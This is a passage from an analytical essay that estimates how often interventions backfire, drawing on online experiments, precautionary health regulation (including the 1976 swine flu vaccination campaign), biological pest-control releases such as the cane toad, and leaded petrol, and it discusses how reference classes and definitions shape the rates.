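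In one test, Bing deliberately made its search results worse. Users had to refine their queries more often to find what they wanted, and over time they lost confidence and came back less often. Dmitriev breaks the number of queries per month into queries per session, sessions per user and the number of users. If poor results raised queries per session by 10% and later cut sessions per user by 15%, total queries would first rise by 10% and then fall to 6.5% below where they started (1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935). A company that used total queries as its measure would at first have mistaken the damage for an improvement.

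How often such reversals happen is uncertain, because few companies run long tests. Most tests last two weeks or less, though at least seven platforms have tested some single changes for three months or more. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. Teams stop tests with very bad early results, so nobody finds out whether those results would have recovered. Workshop participants also thought that published accounts exaggerate how common reversals are, because a reversal makes a better story. These biases work in opposite directions, and the participants had no data to show which is stronger.

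### Use of a product and benefit to its users

All of these rates count a change as harmful when it lowers something the company wants to raise, which may not be what its users want. When Bing let advertisers add extra links to their ads, revenue rose but measures of user experience worsened, probably because the ads took up more of the page. Bing then showed fewer ads, and revenue was still tens of millions of dollars a year higher than before the change, while the measures of user experience were no worse. The first version succeeded on revenue and backfired on user experience, over the same period and against the same comparator.

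Social media companies rank posts mainly by how likely people are to click, comment or share. Cunningham and colleagues cite strong evidence that this keeps people on a platform. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed for three months in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, which was a backfire by the companies' usual measure.

More time on a site is weak evidence that people are better off. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what the site allows, even when they later say they dislike those posts. In a 2022 experiment, Twitter users were less interested in seeing more of the political posts in their feeds than more of the other posts. But the chronological feeds were not clearly better for users. They showed more content from untrustworthy sources than the usual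 ranking did, 70% more on Facebook and 20% more on Instagram, because the usual ranking filtered for quality.

Companies could ask users whether a change has improved their lives, but the answers are rarely conclusive. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking seldom affect satisfaction, well-being or political polarisation enough for a typical experiment to detect. The effects may be tiny, or they may build up over years. A change that slightly lowered the well-being of a billion people might do more harm than most of the failures in Microsoft's records, yet a typical experiment would produce a null result.

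Some harm also falls on people outside the group that received the change. In one experiment, Facebook showed some users fewer positive posts, and they wrote fewer positive posts themselves. Dmitriev points out that this also affected their friends in the comparison group. The two groups became more alike, so the measured difference was smaller than the true effect. In the aid example above, the spillover instead exaggerated the benefit.

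## Precautionary regulation

Precautionary regulation means acting on a suspected risk before anyone has proved it, by banning a product, limiting it, labelling it or, as some people propose for AI, restricting its development. Regulators who suspect that a chemical causes cancer can seldom test a ban on some people first, as a website company can test a change on some of its users, because a ban usually applies to everyone and cancers can take decades to appear. People could die while regulators wait for proof.

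The usual justification is the precautionary principle. Governments agreed in the 1992 Rio Declaration, quoted in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Precautions & nature*, that where damage may be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. *The paralyzing principle* (2002), a critical article in the American policy magazine *Regulation*, describes versions ranging from weak ones that almost anyone would accept to strong ones that would require rethinking regulatory policy. It summarizes the basic idea as avoiding steps that create a risk of harm until clear evidence shows that they are safe.

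Critics of the precautionary principle predict that regulators who follow it will often restrict harmless things. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) checked the examples these critics give. Hansen and Tickner later set out the cases in full in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of a 2013 European Environment Agency report.

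They define a regulatory false positive as a case in which authorities acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gives at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. The term "high confidence" comes from a scale used by the UN's climate panel, on which it starts at 67%. A ban, a restriction or a compulsory label counts as action, but a decision to study the risk further does not.

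### The 88 cases

Hansen and his co-authors searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false positive. For each case, they checked the conclusions of international scientific panels, then national agencies, then journal articles, and they sorted the cases into six categories.

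| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still undecided | 32 | Long-term use of mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Hair dyes and certain cancers |
| Risk trade-off | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false positives have little in common. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected Southern corn leaf blight to ruin much of the harvest again, but the blight did far less damage than the year before. In 1976 the government tried to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which caused bladder cancer in rats by a mechanism that most scientists now consider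 irrelevant to humans.

The fourth case is food irradiation, which kills bacteria and insects. The US Food and Drug Administration withdrew its approval for irradiated canned bacon in 1968, after studies in which animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. It approved no further uses until the 1980s. Reviews by the World Health Organization and others have since found irradiated food safe to eat. Hansen and Tickner limit this verdict to consumers, because they found no similar evidence of safety for the workers who irradiate the food. A stricter reader could therefore move the case to the undecided group, leaving only three false positives.

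Four false positives in 88 cases is a rate of 4.5%. Leaving out the 32 undecided cases raises it to 4 in 56, or 7.1%. If all 32 risks turned out not to exist, the rate could be as high as 36 in 88, or 41%. This is an upper limit because an alarm counts as a false positive only if it led to regulation, and some of the undecided ones, such as the claim that night lights cause leukaemia, may not have.

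The size of the undecided group depends on the 67% threshold. A risk that is 60% likely to be absent stays undecided, so a long list of such risks would contain many false alarms, none of which would be counted. Showing that something is harmless is also difficult. According to Hansen and Tickner, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its category for things that probably do not cause cancer.

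### Accusations and regulations

The 88 cases are accusations, and most come from a few authors who were looking for examples of excessive caution. One source, a 1998 review of "unfounded health scares" by the American Council on Science and Health, is listed beside 28 of them. The 4.5% is the share of these accusations that held up, and none of the percentages measures how often precautionary regulations turn out to be mistaken.

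Suppose a government has issued 2,000 precautionary regulations, and 200 of them were false positives, meaning they dealt with risks that did not exist. Critics publish 88 complaints, four of them about regulations in that group of 200. The true rate of false positives is 10%, but the rate among the complaints is 4.5%. If only four of the 2,000 regulations had been false positives, and critics had complained about all four, the true rate would be 0.2% and the rate among the 88 complaints would still be 4.5%.

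The study does establish that most of the critics' examples were poor ones. Hansen and Tickner suggest that some industry groups complain of over-regulation as a strategy, and cite a leaked lobbyist's memo among their evidence. If so, that would help explain why so many complaints failed, but it gives no information about regulations that nobody complained about.

They also conclude that false positives are rare compared with false negatives, which are real dangers that regulators ignored. Their false negatives include the case studies in the European Environment Agency's earlier report, from 2001, which covered only false negatives. Comparing cases collected by people worried about too little regulation with cases collected by people worried about too much can't show which mistake is more common.

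Regulators' record of false positives would be a misleading reference class if they began to act sooner on weaker evidence. The 2013 chapter describes regulators who have been slow to act because industries challenge them, courts demand more analysis and agencies themselves prefer not to admit a problem. Such regulators act mainly on strong evidence, so they make few false positives. They would be wrong more often if they acted on weaker evidence. Hansen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that worries about false positives are no reasonable argument against applying the precautionary principle from now on.

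### Cox's objection

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, called the attempt to count false positives an excellent idea but thought Hansen and colleagues used unsound criteria. He argued that they labelled many very uncertain risks as real although nobody had demonstrated any actual or potential harm. Regulators often overestimate danger on purpose, to be safe, and he objected that the study took these estimates as the true values and, for dioxin, treated an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence of a real danger. He also said it accepted ambiguous statistical associations between an exposure and a disease as proof of cause, and counted the lack of a known safe dose as a reason to call a risk real.

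Criteria like these could classify even a non-existent risk as real, in which case Hansen and colleagues would have found few false positives no matter how many there were.

Cox's argument widens the range of possible rates more than it raises the rate. If half of the 28 "real" risks were reclassified as undecided, the share of confirmed false positives would still be 4 in 88, or 4.5%. The rate among decided cases would rise from 7.1% to 9.5%, and the upper limit would rise from 41% to 57%. To raise the 4.5% figure, Cox would have to show that some of these risks do not exist, which is harder than showing that the evidence for them is weak.

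Hansen and his co-authors published a response in the same journal that year. In the later chapter, Hansen and Tickner accept that sorting the cases involves judgement and that other researchers might sort some of them differently. They made their categories as transparent as they could so that others can repeat the exercise, and they say the large number of cases makes them confident in the main result. A large number of cases protects against occasional misjudgements but not against a criterion that is too lenient, because the resulting errors would all go in the same direction.

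The chapter also has no equivalent of the 67% bar when it calls a risk real. It requires that a hazard exists and that people are exposed to it. Requiring 67% confidence in both directions would probably have left more than 32 cases undecided.

### False positives and backfires

Most false positives are not backfires because, like null results in medicine, they leave people's health no worse than it would otherwise have been. Hansen and Tickner judge that the costs of their four cases were mainly economic, and they note some gains, such as new research on crop diseases.

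If health and money are measured on the same scale, nearly every false positive counts as a backfire, and a high backfire rate can be a sign of good policy. Suppose each regulation costs 1 point and prevents 10 points of harm when the risk is real. A regulator acts on ten suspected risks, each with a 20% chance of being real. On average, eight regulations lose 1 point each and two gain 9 points each, so the total is +10 with a backfire rate of 80%. By contrast, only 1% of the hundred aid projects described above backfired, but their total was negative. With these numbers, regulating is worthwhile whenever the risk has more than a 10% chance of being real. A regulator who waited for near-certainty would have few false positives but would prevent much less harm.

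A regulation against a real danger can also backfire. The 88 cases include DDT, an insecticide that Hansen and Tickner class as a real risk. Roger Bate, a critic they cite, gave a speech called *How Precaution Kills*, about the decline of DDT and the return of malaria. DDT could be dangerous, and giving it up could still have caused more deaths than it prevented. Checking only whether the risk was real would not reveal this.

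Nuclear power raises the same possibility. John Graham, an American specialist in risk regulation, argued that a de facto halt to new reactors after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 left the United States dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner reply that the halt had mostly financial causes. By late 1975, more than three years before the accident, power companies had deferred 122 of the 191 reactors planned or under construction and cancelled nine. If they are right, precaution changed little, because the United States would have built few new reactors without it.

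The definition also excludes harm from alarms that led to no regulation. After a small study in 1998 suggested a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, vaccination rates fell in the United Kingdom. Large studies found no link, and health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. The case is therefore excluded, whatever illness followed from the missed vaccinations.

### The swine flu campaign of 1976

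The swine flu campaign was a false positive in which the precaution injured people. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new strain of flu, and one of them died after a forced march. The strain was similar to the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919.

American officials reasoned from base rates. As far as they knew, no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic, and new strains usually appeared at the end of one flu season and spread widely in the next. According to one theory, deadly strains return every sixty or seventy years. According to another, epidemics come every eleven years, which people took as a sign of trouble in 1977. That theory was based on just three epidemics, in 1946, 1957 and 1968, and eleven years after the last of these was 1979.

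In March, most members of the government's advisory committee on immunisation wanted to vaccinate everyone as soon as possible. One member suggested making the vaccine but storing it until signs of an epidemic were clearer, on the grounds that one should be careful about putting foreign material into 200 million people. The minutes record no real discussion of this proposal. The argument against it was the need for speed, since in 1957 only about a quarter of the vaccine had reached patients before massive outbreaks began.

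President Ford asked Congress for $135 million for a swine flu vaccination campaign. Two studies then suggested that the virus was mild. In one, English researchers gave it to six volunteers, and four developed minor symptoms. The campaign went ahead and vaccinated about 40 million people before the authorities suspended it over reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they knew of 107 cases and six deaths. The disease affected one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others. Swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter.

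At those rates, 40 million vaccinations would lead to between 200 and 400 cases, of which fewer than 40 would have occurred anyway. The December figure of 107 is lower, probably because it was an early count. The campaign caused some deaths and a few hundred serious illnesses, and prevented no flu. The federal government spent over $100 million on it, and state and local agencies spent about $24 million. The 4,100 lawsuits that followed probably cost the government about another $100 million.

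The campaign had no effect on flu but harmed people's health, so it counts as a backfire only if its aim was to protect health in general.

The decision may still have been reasonable. Suppose the campaign had reached all 200 million people, with one case of the nerve disease per 100,000. There would have been 2,000 cases and, if 6 in 107 patients died, about 110 deaths. The relatively mild pandemic of 1968 killed about 33,000 Americans. If vaccination could halve the deaths in a pandemic of that size, the campaign would save lives on average as long as the chance of a pandemic was above 0.7%. Hansen and Tickner also think that, even with hindsight, the decision was not obviously wrong.

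The campaign compares less favorably with storing the vaccine. Storage would have avoided nearly all of the harm in a year without an epidemic, but in an epidemic year the delay would have caused some deaths. The strong version of the precautionary principle doesn't help to choose between the two options, because both the flu and the vaccine were unproven risks.

### Removing one hazard and raising another

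Mass vaccination traded a risk of flu for a small risk of nerve disease. Regulators call this a risk trade-off, in which an attempt to reduce one risk creates another. If the new risk is larger than the old one, the regulation has backfired. Hansen and Tickner list six risk trade-offs and count all of them as wrongly labelled false positives, since the original risk was not shown to be absent. The six are nitrites in meat, a chemical sprayed on apples, a grain fumigant, a detergent ingredient, a sun lotion ingredient and toxins in breast milk.

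Their main example is nitrites, which producers have used to cure bacon, ham and sausages for centuries. Nitrites stop the growth of the bacterium that causes botulism, a rare and often fatal form of food poisoning. From 1899 until the early 1980s, commercially cured meat caused only seven outbreaks of botulism in the United States and Canada, with nine deaths. In the 1970s, scientists found that nitrites react with other substances in the body to form nitrosamines, which cause cancer. The American government considered a ban, but no single substitute did everything that nitrites did.

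Officials decided against a ban. In 1978 the Department of Agriculture ordered producers to use less nitrite and to add a form of vitamin C or a similar chemical, which hinders nitrosamines from forming. It then tested bacon and helped plants that failed to comply. Within a year after testing began, nearly all bacon had no confirmable levels of nitrosamines. The nitrite left in cured meat eventually fell to a fifth of its earlier level, without weakening the protection against botulism.

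Suppose, using invented figures, that nitrosamines cause 50 cancer deaths a year, that a ban would prevent all of them but cause 80 botulism deaths, and that the limit would leave 10 cancer deaths and no botulism deaths.

| Policy | Cancer deaths | Botulism deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Ban | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Limit with added vitamin C | 10 | 0 | 10 |

An evaluator who counted only cancers would rank the ban first, but on total deaths the ban backfires and the limit is best. Nobody knows how many people would die of botulism under a ban, and the nine historical deaths are a poor guide because they occurred while producers were using nitrites.

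The second harm never happened because there was no ban. The six trade-offs and four false positives together make up 11% of the cases, but not all of them backfired, because they include the nitrite rules, which worked.

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give risk trade-offs, in which reducing one risk creates another. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2008) reviewed many alleged examples in *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs*. They found that in some, the second risk had never appeared, and that in many others, regulators could have foreseen and avoided it by looking for safer alternatives or consulting more of the people affected. They concluded that trade-offs are not a reasonable argument against the precautionary principle.

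In a comment on that study, *The precautionary principle and risk--risk tradeoffs*, Graham and Wiener (2008) argue that a trade-off is still real even if a better option existed, just as climate change is real even though cleaner energy exists. They add that the proposed alternatives also have risks. For example, Hansen and his co-authors suggested replacing the petrol additive MTBE with ethanol, without considering that farmers might clear forests to grow corn for it.

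Graham and Wiener's argument is stronger for estimating a base rate, because avoidable backfires still count as backfires, and regulators who failed to look for alternatives in the past may do so again. Hansen and his co-authors' point matters more to a regulator who has searched thoroughly for side effects, because past regulations made without such a search are less comparable to the new one.

### Counting all the effects of a regulation

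A backfire rate for regulations would need an estimate of each one's total effect, including unintended harms. According to a National Academies discussion of risk assessment, cautious estimates protect people only under certain assumptions, one of which is that regulators can remove a hazard without creating significant new risks. Compliance costs can create such risks. Shamoun, Calabrese and colleagues describe "health-health analysis", which is based on the observation that consumers pay part of these costs and so have less to spend on their own safety. If every $50 million of costs to consumers led to one extra death, a rule that saved three lives and cost them $200 million would cause four deaths, and so do net harm even without any direct side effect. This result depends heavily on the $50 million figure, which is invented here and would be hard to measure.

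According to the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, most US federal agencies have had to analyse the costs and benefits of their largest regulations since 1981. They submit the analysis with the draft rule, so it is a forecast. Suppose that the true net benefits of proposed rules follow a bell curve centred on zero, that forecasting errors have the same spread, and that an agency issues every rule with a positive forecast. By the formula used above for medical trials, with τ equal to 1, a quarter of the issued rules would do net harm although every analysis showed a benefit.

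To find the real share, evaluators would have to return to each rule years later and estimate what would have happened without it. Hansen and Tickner note that this estimate must include the effects of whatever people used instead. They found no complete estimate of costs and benefits even for food irradiation, one of their four accepted cases. Food-borne illness cost the United States up to $5.3 billion a year by one estimate, and irradiating a tenth of the country's poultry might have saved up to $50 million of that. But better slaughterhouse hygiene might have achieved the same, and consumers were reluctant to buy irradiated food even after regulators allowed it.

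## Introduced species and other technologies

Nobody has gone back to every regulation decades later to check whether it did more harm than good, but entomologists have come closer to doing this for classical biological control, in which people collect a pest's natural enemies from its home region and release them where it has become a problem. The first famous success came in California in 1888, when an imported Australian beetle helped bring an insect, the cottony cushion scale, under control. By 2006, a world database listed 7,094 introductions of 2,677 species of insects and other invertebrates (Hajek, Hurley and colleagues, 2016, *Exotic biological control agents*). About 80% of the introductions targeted insects and 18% targeted weeds.

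The record of biological control releases is unusually good because it includes the releases that failed. The released species, called agents, breed and spread on their own, so one release can suppress a weed for generations, but people can rarely remove an agent that starts eating something else. Researchers are now looking for an insect to control the cactus moth, which was itself released as a control agent.

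Most of the figures below count harm to species that an agent was not meant to attack. By the strict definition, this harm is a side effect, like the extra adverse events from compression stockings, not a backfire. It becomes a backfire if the release was meant to protect plants and wildlife in general.

### Agents released against weeds

Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, counted 512 agents released against weeds by May 2012, most of them insects and the rest mites, fungi and nematode worms. They found records of 43 agents attacking other plants and graded the damage to each plant on a five-step scale adapted from one that New Zealand's regulator uses.

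| Worst recorded effect on another plant | Agents | Agents with an effect at least this bad |
|---|---|---|
| None recorded | 469 | – |
| Minimal: occasional feeding, and the agent seldom develops on the plant | 33 | 43 (8.4%) |
| Minor: seasonal feeding on under half of the plants, which recover | 6 | 10 (2.0%) |
| Moderate: the agent settles on the plant and reduces its reproduction across a population | 2 | 4 (0.8%) |
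| Major: a readily detectable effect on the plant's population | 1 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Massive: rapid population decline or loss of the species | 1 | 1 (0.2%) |

Suckling and Sforza give a combined total of four agents for the three worst grades. The plants they list under each agent show how many agents fall in each grade.

The rate of harm falls from 8.4% to 0.2% as the harm threshold rises. Suckling and Sforza treat only the top three grades as significant, because plant populations suffer only at those grades, so they report a safety record of over 99% for weed control. Someone who objects to any feeding on a native plant could use the same data to report a rate of harm ten times higher.

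The last row depends on whether a release is held responsible for harm the agent does after spreading elsewhere. In 1957 people released the cactus moth in the Caribbean to control native prickly pears that they considered weeds. It later reached Florida, either by itself or on nursery plants, and now threatens a critically endangered cactus there. *Shifting paradigms in the history of classical biological control* (Heimpel and Cock 2017) omits this case from its list of harmful introductions because nobody deliberately took the moth to the United States. That would be a fair way to judge American officials, but a Caribbean official estimating the risk of a release needs to count the case. The moth also accounts for at least seven of the 11 instances of harm that Suckling and Sforza grade as moderate or worse, so harm here has a heavy tail, as Kokotajlo and Oprea suspected for charity.

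Another review, *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?* (Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer, 2019), found more attacks. Of the 457 agents it covered, all released by 2008, 60 (13.1%) had attacked plants other than their target weeds in the field. Countries often borrow an agent that has worked elsewhere, so these agents accounted for 1,517 separate releases, of which 122 (8.0%) led to an attack. The 13.1% figure suits an official considering a new species, and the 8.0% figure suits one considering a release of any kind.

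Hinz and colleagues sorted attacks by how long they last instead of by size. Collateral damage is brief feeding on unrelated plants after a swarm of agents has run out of the weed. Spillover affects relatives of the weed but stops when the weed disappears. In a sustained attack, the agent can live on the other plant indefinitely without the weed. Of 132 cases, 14% were collateral damage, 44% were spillover and 33% were sustained, with the rest unclear. They judged that only two agents (0.4%) showing sustained attack could reduce whole populations of other plants, or three (0.7%) if the cactus moth is included.

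The denominator also matters, because an agent that dies out after release can't harm anything. Suckling and Sforza cite an estimate that 61% of weed agents establish themselves. If that holds for their 512 agents, about 312 survived, and the share with at least a moderate effect rises from 0.8% to 1.3%.

Researchers have recorded releases of weed biocontrol agents much better than their effects. In New Zealand, which probably has the most thorough surveys, eight of 50 agents (16%) attacked plants other than their targets. But surveyors had systematically checked only 33 of the 50, and the rate among those was 24%. Evidence of the agents' effects on the weeds is weaker still. According to Chicago Botanic Garden's *How Often Do Biocontrol Agents Get the Job Done?*, fewer than 3% of the more than 425 papers in one review were designed well enough to show what an agent did to the weed's population.

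Suckling and Sforza think it unlikely that many serious harms have escaped notice. This is plausible for harm to a conspicuous cactus in Florida, but less so for indirect harms, in which an agent affects a species it never touches. For example, other weeds replaced St John's wort in North America after a beetle suppressed it. Suckling and Sforza list four such cases, involving five agents, but consider two hypothetical. Counting only the two firmer cases would raise the 0.8% figure to 1.0%, and counting all four would raise it to 1.6%.

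### Insects against insects

Attacks on non-target species seem at least as common among agents released against insects. Hajek and colleagues cite a study of 313 parasitoids (insects whose young develop on or in another insect and kill it) introduced to North America, of which 16% had attacked non-target species. In a 1988 survey of 243 agents in Hawaii, the figure was 22%.

Serious harm again looks rare. Among more than 2,000 agents released against insects and mites, Hajek and colleagues report measured harm to native wildlife from eight, or under 0.4%. A year later, Heimpel and Cock used a stricter standard, requiring well-documented effects on populations of native species, mostly from field experiments. Their list includes only two insects released against insects, or about 0.1%. Although Matthew Cock worked on both papers, their lists share only one species, a parasitic fly that Americans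 imported in the early twentieth century to control the gypsy moth. It turned out to attack at least 200 species of native moths and butterflies.

One of the eight cases is disputed. A fly released in Fiji against a coconut pest supposedly exterminated both the pest and another native moth, but a 2006 reassessment concluded that nobody could be sure without a full survey. Eight may also be an undercount. Critics of biological control say that harm is missing from the records because hardly anyone has looked for it, while some supporters take the lack of records as a sign that there is little harm to find. Hajek and colleagues expect closer study to reveal more harm from biological control, at least locally, but equally to reveal more harm from the pests. An agent that harms a few native insects may still do less damage than the pest or the insecticide that farmers would otherwise spray.

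### The cane toad

Heimpel and Cock list ten harmful agents, six of them insects. The other four, the Indian mongoose, mosquitofish, the cane toad and a predatory snail, are the most notorious. They compare these ten agents with 226 insect pests and 57 weeds that agents have partly or completely controlled, and conclude that far less than 1% of cases were harmful. But their successes include only insect agents, and they count pests controlled rather than agents released. The six harmful insects are about 0.2% of the 2,677 species in the database. The rate for vertebrates and snails could be very high, but the paper doesn't give the number released for pest control.

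In 1935 the government entomologist Reg Mungomery brought cane toads from Hawaii to Queensland to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads are poisonous and killed many of the native predators that tried to eat them. According to Live Science's *Everyone Agreed*, the first survey of their effect on Australian animals did not appear until 1975.

The toads may also have failed to help the sugar growers. Shine, Ward-Fear and Brown (2020) found in *A famous failure* that sugar production did not rise significantly after the release. They suggest that the toads reduced predation on the beetles, by eating ants and poisoning lizards, and increased the number of crop-eating rodents, which can eat toads safely. If these effects harmed the crop more than the toads helped it by eating beetles, the release backfired in the strict sense, because it worsened the crop it was meant to protect.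 The production figures alone show only a null result, and nobody had examined them until 85 years after the toads arrived.

### Before and after host testing

Before releasing an agent, researchers now keep it in quarantine and offer it other species to see what it will attack. Hinz and colleagues divide the testing of weed agents into three periods. Until 1960, researchers did no tests or checked only that an agent would leave crops alone. From 1961 to 1990 they tested more of the weed's relatives, but usually ones from its home region. Since about 1990 they have increasingly tested plants native to the place of release.

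| | Released by 1960 | Released 1991–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that attacked another plant | 18.2% | 9.9% |
| Releases that led to an attack | 14.8% | 5.3% |
| Agents that caused a sustained attack | 12% | 1% |

The older tests could miss risks to native plants, as they did with the thistle weevil *Rhinocyllus conicus*. In the 1960s, researchers tested the weevil on only one native North American thistle, and only for adult feeding. After its release in 1969, it attacked several native species, and population models predict that it will contribute to the decline of Pitcher's thistle, which is legally protected as a threatened species.

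Much of the improvement probably comes from testing the right plants. Of 62 kinds of attack that researchers had not predicted, 58 were on plants that nobody had tested. Tests had wrongly suggested that the plant was safe in only four cases. By 1991–2008, 70% of the recorded attacks were ones that researchers had predicted or could have predicted from their tests. The 9.9% in the table therefore includes damage that regulators knew about and accepted, so it overstates how often the damage surprised them.

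These figures favour using the recent period as the reference class for a release today, at least in countries that require the newer tests. Suckling and Sforza say that regulators would not now permit the releases that did the worst damage. Hajek and colleagues describe the same change happening later for insect agents, with Australian researchers starting such tests only in the 1980s. Van Driesche and Hoddle (2016), in *Non-target effects of insect biocontrol agents and trends in host specificity*, examined 158 species from 1985 to 2015. Hinz and colleagues cite this work as showing that newer agents attack fewer kinds of insect.

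Recent agents have also had less time to do noticeable harm. A widely read paper on the thistle weevil's damage came out in 1997, 28 years after the weevil's release. The fly imported to control the gypsy moth had been in the United States for almost a century before an influential study in 2000 showed how heavily it attacked native silk moths. Hinz and colleagues left out agents released after 2008 for this reason, but the newest agents they counted had still been in the wild for only about ten years.

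The recent class is also small. Suckling and Sforza added 147 agents to an older catalogue of weed releases. All four agents that did serious harm date from about 1990 or earlier, so none should be among the 147. But if the true rate of serious harm were 2%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 147. The recent class therefore can't rule out a rate more than twice the 0.8% for the whole record.

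Host tests also don't protect against many indirect harms. Two of the five kinds of side effect that van Driesche and Hoddle list are direct attacks, on native insects or on useful introduced ones, which a test might detect. Others, such as competing with native predators for prey, don't involve attacking the wrong species. Heimpel and Cock found no direct harm that met their standard from any release after the 1960s, but they found indirect harm from releases as late as the 1990s. Three fly species whose young live in the seed heads of weeds became abundant without suppressing the weeds. The flies were extra food for native animals, which grew more numerous and upset the balance among other species. Suckling and Sforza call one case involving two of these flies hypothetical.

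Taylor and Snyder also suggest caution because mistakes in predicting what a specialised agent will eat may be rare but unusually damaging. A sensible forecaster might therefore use the recent period to estimate how often a new agent will attack the wrong plant, and the whole record to estimate the chance of slow or indirect harm.

Stricter testing has led to fewer successful first introductions. They averaged 1.2 a year from 1998 to 2012, down from 4.0 a year over the previous 20 years, though part of the fall reflects delays in reporting. Heimpel and Cock think that regulators probably gave up some benefits.

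### Leaded petrol

Most technologies have no list of releases, so anyone estimating how often they backfire has to start from individual cases. Leaded petrol is one of the clearest cases because its benefit appeared immediately and its main harm took decades to prove. In 1922 oil companies began adding tetraethyl lead to petrol, and General Motors promoted it. The additive prevented knocking, in which fuel ignites at the wrong moment in the cylinder, so engineers could build more powerful engines.

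The first warning came within a few years, when a cluster of workers exposed to the compound at a New Jersey refinery fell ill. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* reports that 80% of those affected had convulsions and five died. Producers paused and then resumed. In an April 1925 speech quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned of the danger to the wider public. He predicted that poisoning would develop so slowly that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens". He repeated his concerns at a government hearing in May, but the companies kept selling leaded petrol.

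Use of leaded petrol grew quickly after the Second World War and peaked in the 1970s and 1980s, when almost every country used it. In February 1972, the US Environmental Protection Agency first proposed limiting lead in petrol on health grounds. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* describes how hard it was to find scientists who would publicly support the proposal, since few published studies supported it. The agency relied on changes in the blood, which it interpreted as early signs of nerve damage. Later research linked lead to lower intelligence and behavioural problems in children, and to heart disease, strokes and early death in adults. Researchers now think that no level of exposure is safe and that leaded petrol caused millions of premature deaths.

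A historian who counted harmful technologies at different dates would have recorded leaded petrol in different ways.

| Date of count | Known benefit | Known harm | Likely entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | Better engines | Deaths of refinery workers, and a warning about exhaust fumes | Success with a workplace hazard |
| 1960 | Better engines in many more cars | Little more evidence about the public | Success |
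| 1990 | Better engines, though cars could run without lead | Damage to children's brains and adults' hearts | Serious harm |

The true toll was much higher in 1960 than in 1930, but the entry would have looked no worse, because use had grown faster than the evidence. A historian using Hansen and Tickner's categories for regulators' alarms would probably have put the danger to the public under "evidence still undecided" at both dates. A count that left out undecided cases would have missed what *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* calls by far the most profound of three great episodes of lead exposure. The other two were in ancient Rome and in seventeenth- and eighteenth-century Europe.

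Even the 1990 entry would have had opponents. *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline* describes how Octel, a company that campaigned against the phase-out, ran newspaper advertisements in New Zealand about the cancer risk from benzene, which high-octane unleaded petrol was expected to produce in larger amounts. In late 1994 the country's energy minister began to waver. Like the argument over nitrites in bacon, this one was about a risk trade-off, and it was fair to compare the risks. But the advertisements ignored other likely carcinogens that producers added to leaded petrol to stop lead from building up in engines.

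By the strict definition, leaded petrol did not backfire. Its makers added lead to stop engines from knocking, and this worked for decades. The lead harmed people's health, but health was not the outcome they were trying to improve.

### Counting inventions

A list of major inventions can give almost any rate of harm, which is a problem for the claim, sometimes made in debates including those about AI, that most major inventions have turned out well. One reason is that there is no rule for where one invention ends and the next begins. Suppose a historian lists 20 inventions, including the motor car, and judges all of them good on balance, for a harm rate of 0%. A colleague splits the car into the engine, the gearbox, the air-filled tyre and leaded petrol, and finds one harmful invention out of 23, or 4%. A third historian lists only petrol additives and finds two of five harmful, or 40%.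 All three could agree about the effects of every item and still get these different rates.

Entomologists avoid the worst of this problem because the species in the biological control database are distinct, but they still get different rates depending on whether they count species or releases.

Limiting a list to "major" inventions also biases it, because an invention becomes major when many people use it, and people seldom keep using something they know is harming them. Inventions whose harms are slow or fall on someone other than the user can still make the list, but abandoned inventions do not. A register of biological control, by contrast, includes the agents that died out. Lists of terrible inventions have the opposite bias, as did the critics' list of 88 alleged false alarms about health and the environment.

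A historian with a perfect list would still need to compare benefits and harms of different kinds. Suppose five technologies each add 10 points of convenience but reduce health by 0, 1, 2, 5 and 12 points respectively. The share that did net harm depends on how many points of convenience a point of health is worth.

| Value of one point of health, in points of convenience | Technologies that did net harm |
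|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 6 | 60% |
| 11 | 80% |

Setting the values in advance would stop a historian from choosing them to fit a preferred answer. People would still disagree about them, because drivers who enjoyed better engines and parents whose children breathed the exhaust had good reasons to choose different values.

Drugs and control agents are easier to count partly because releasing one now requires permission, and each application leaves a record. But regulators also reject some candidates, so the backfire rates from these records describe only technologies that passed a check. Those rates are likely to be too low for technologies that anyone may sell without one.

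## Research programmes on dangerous technologies

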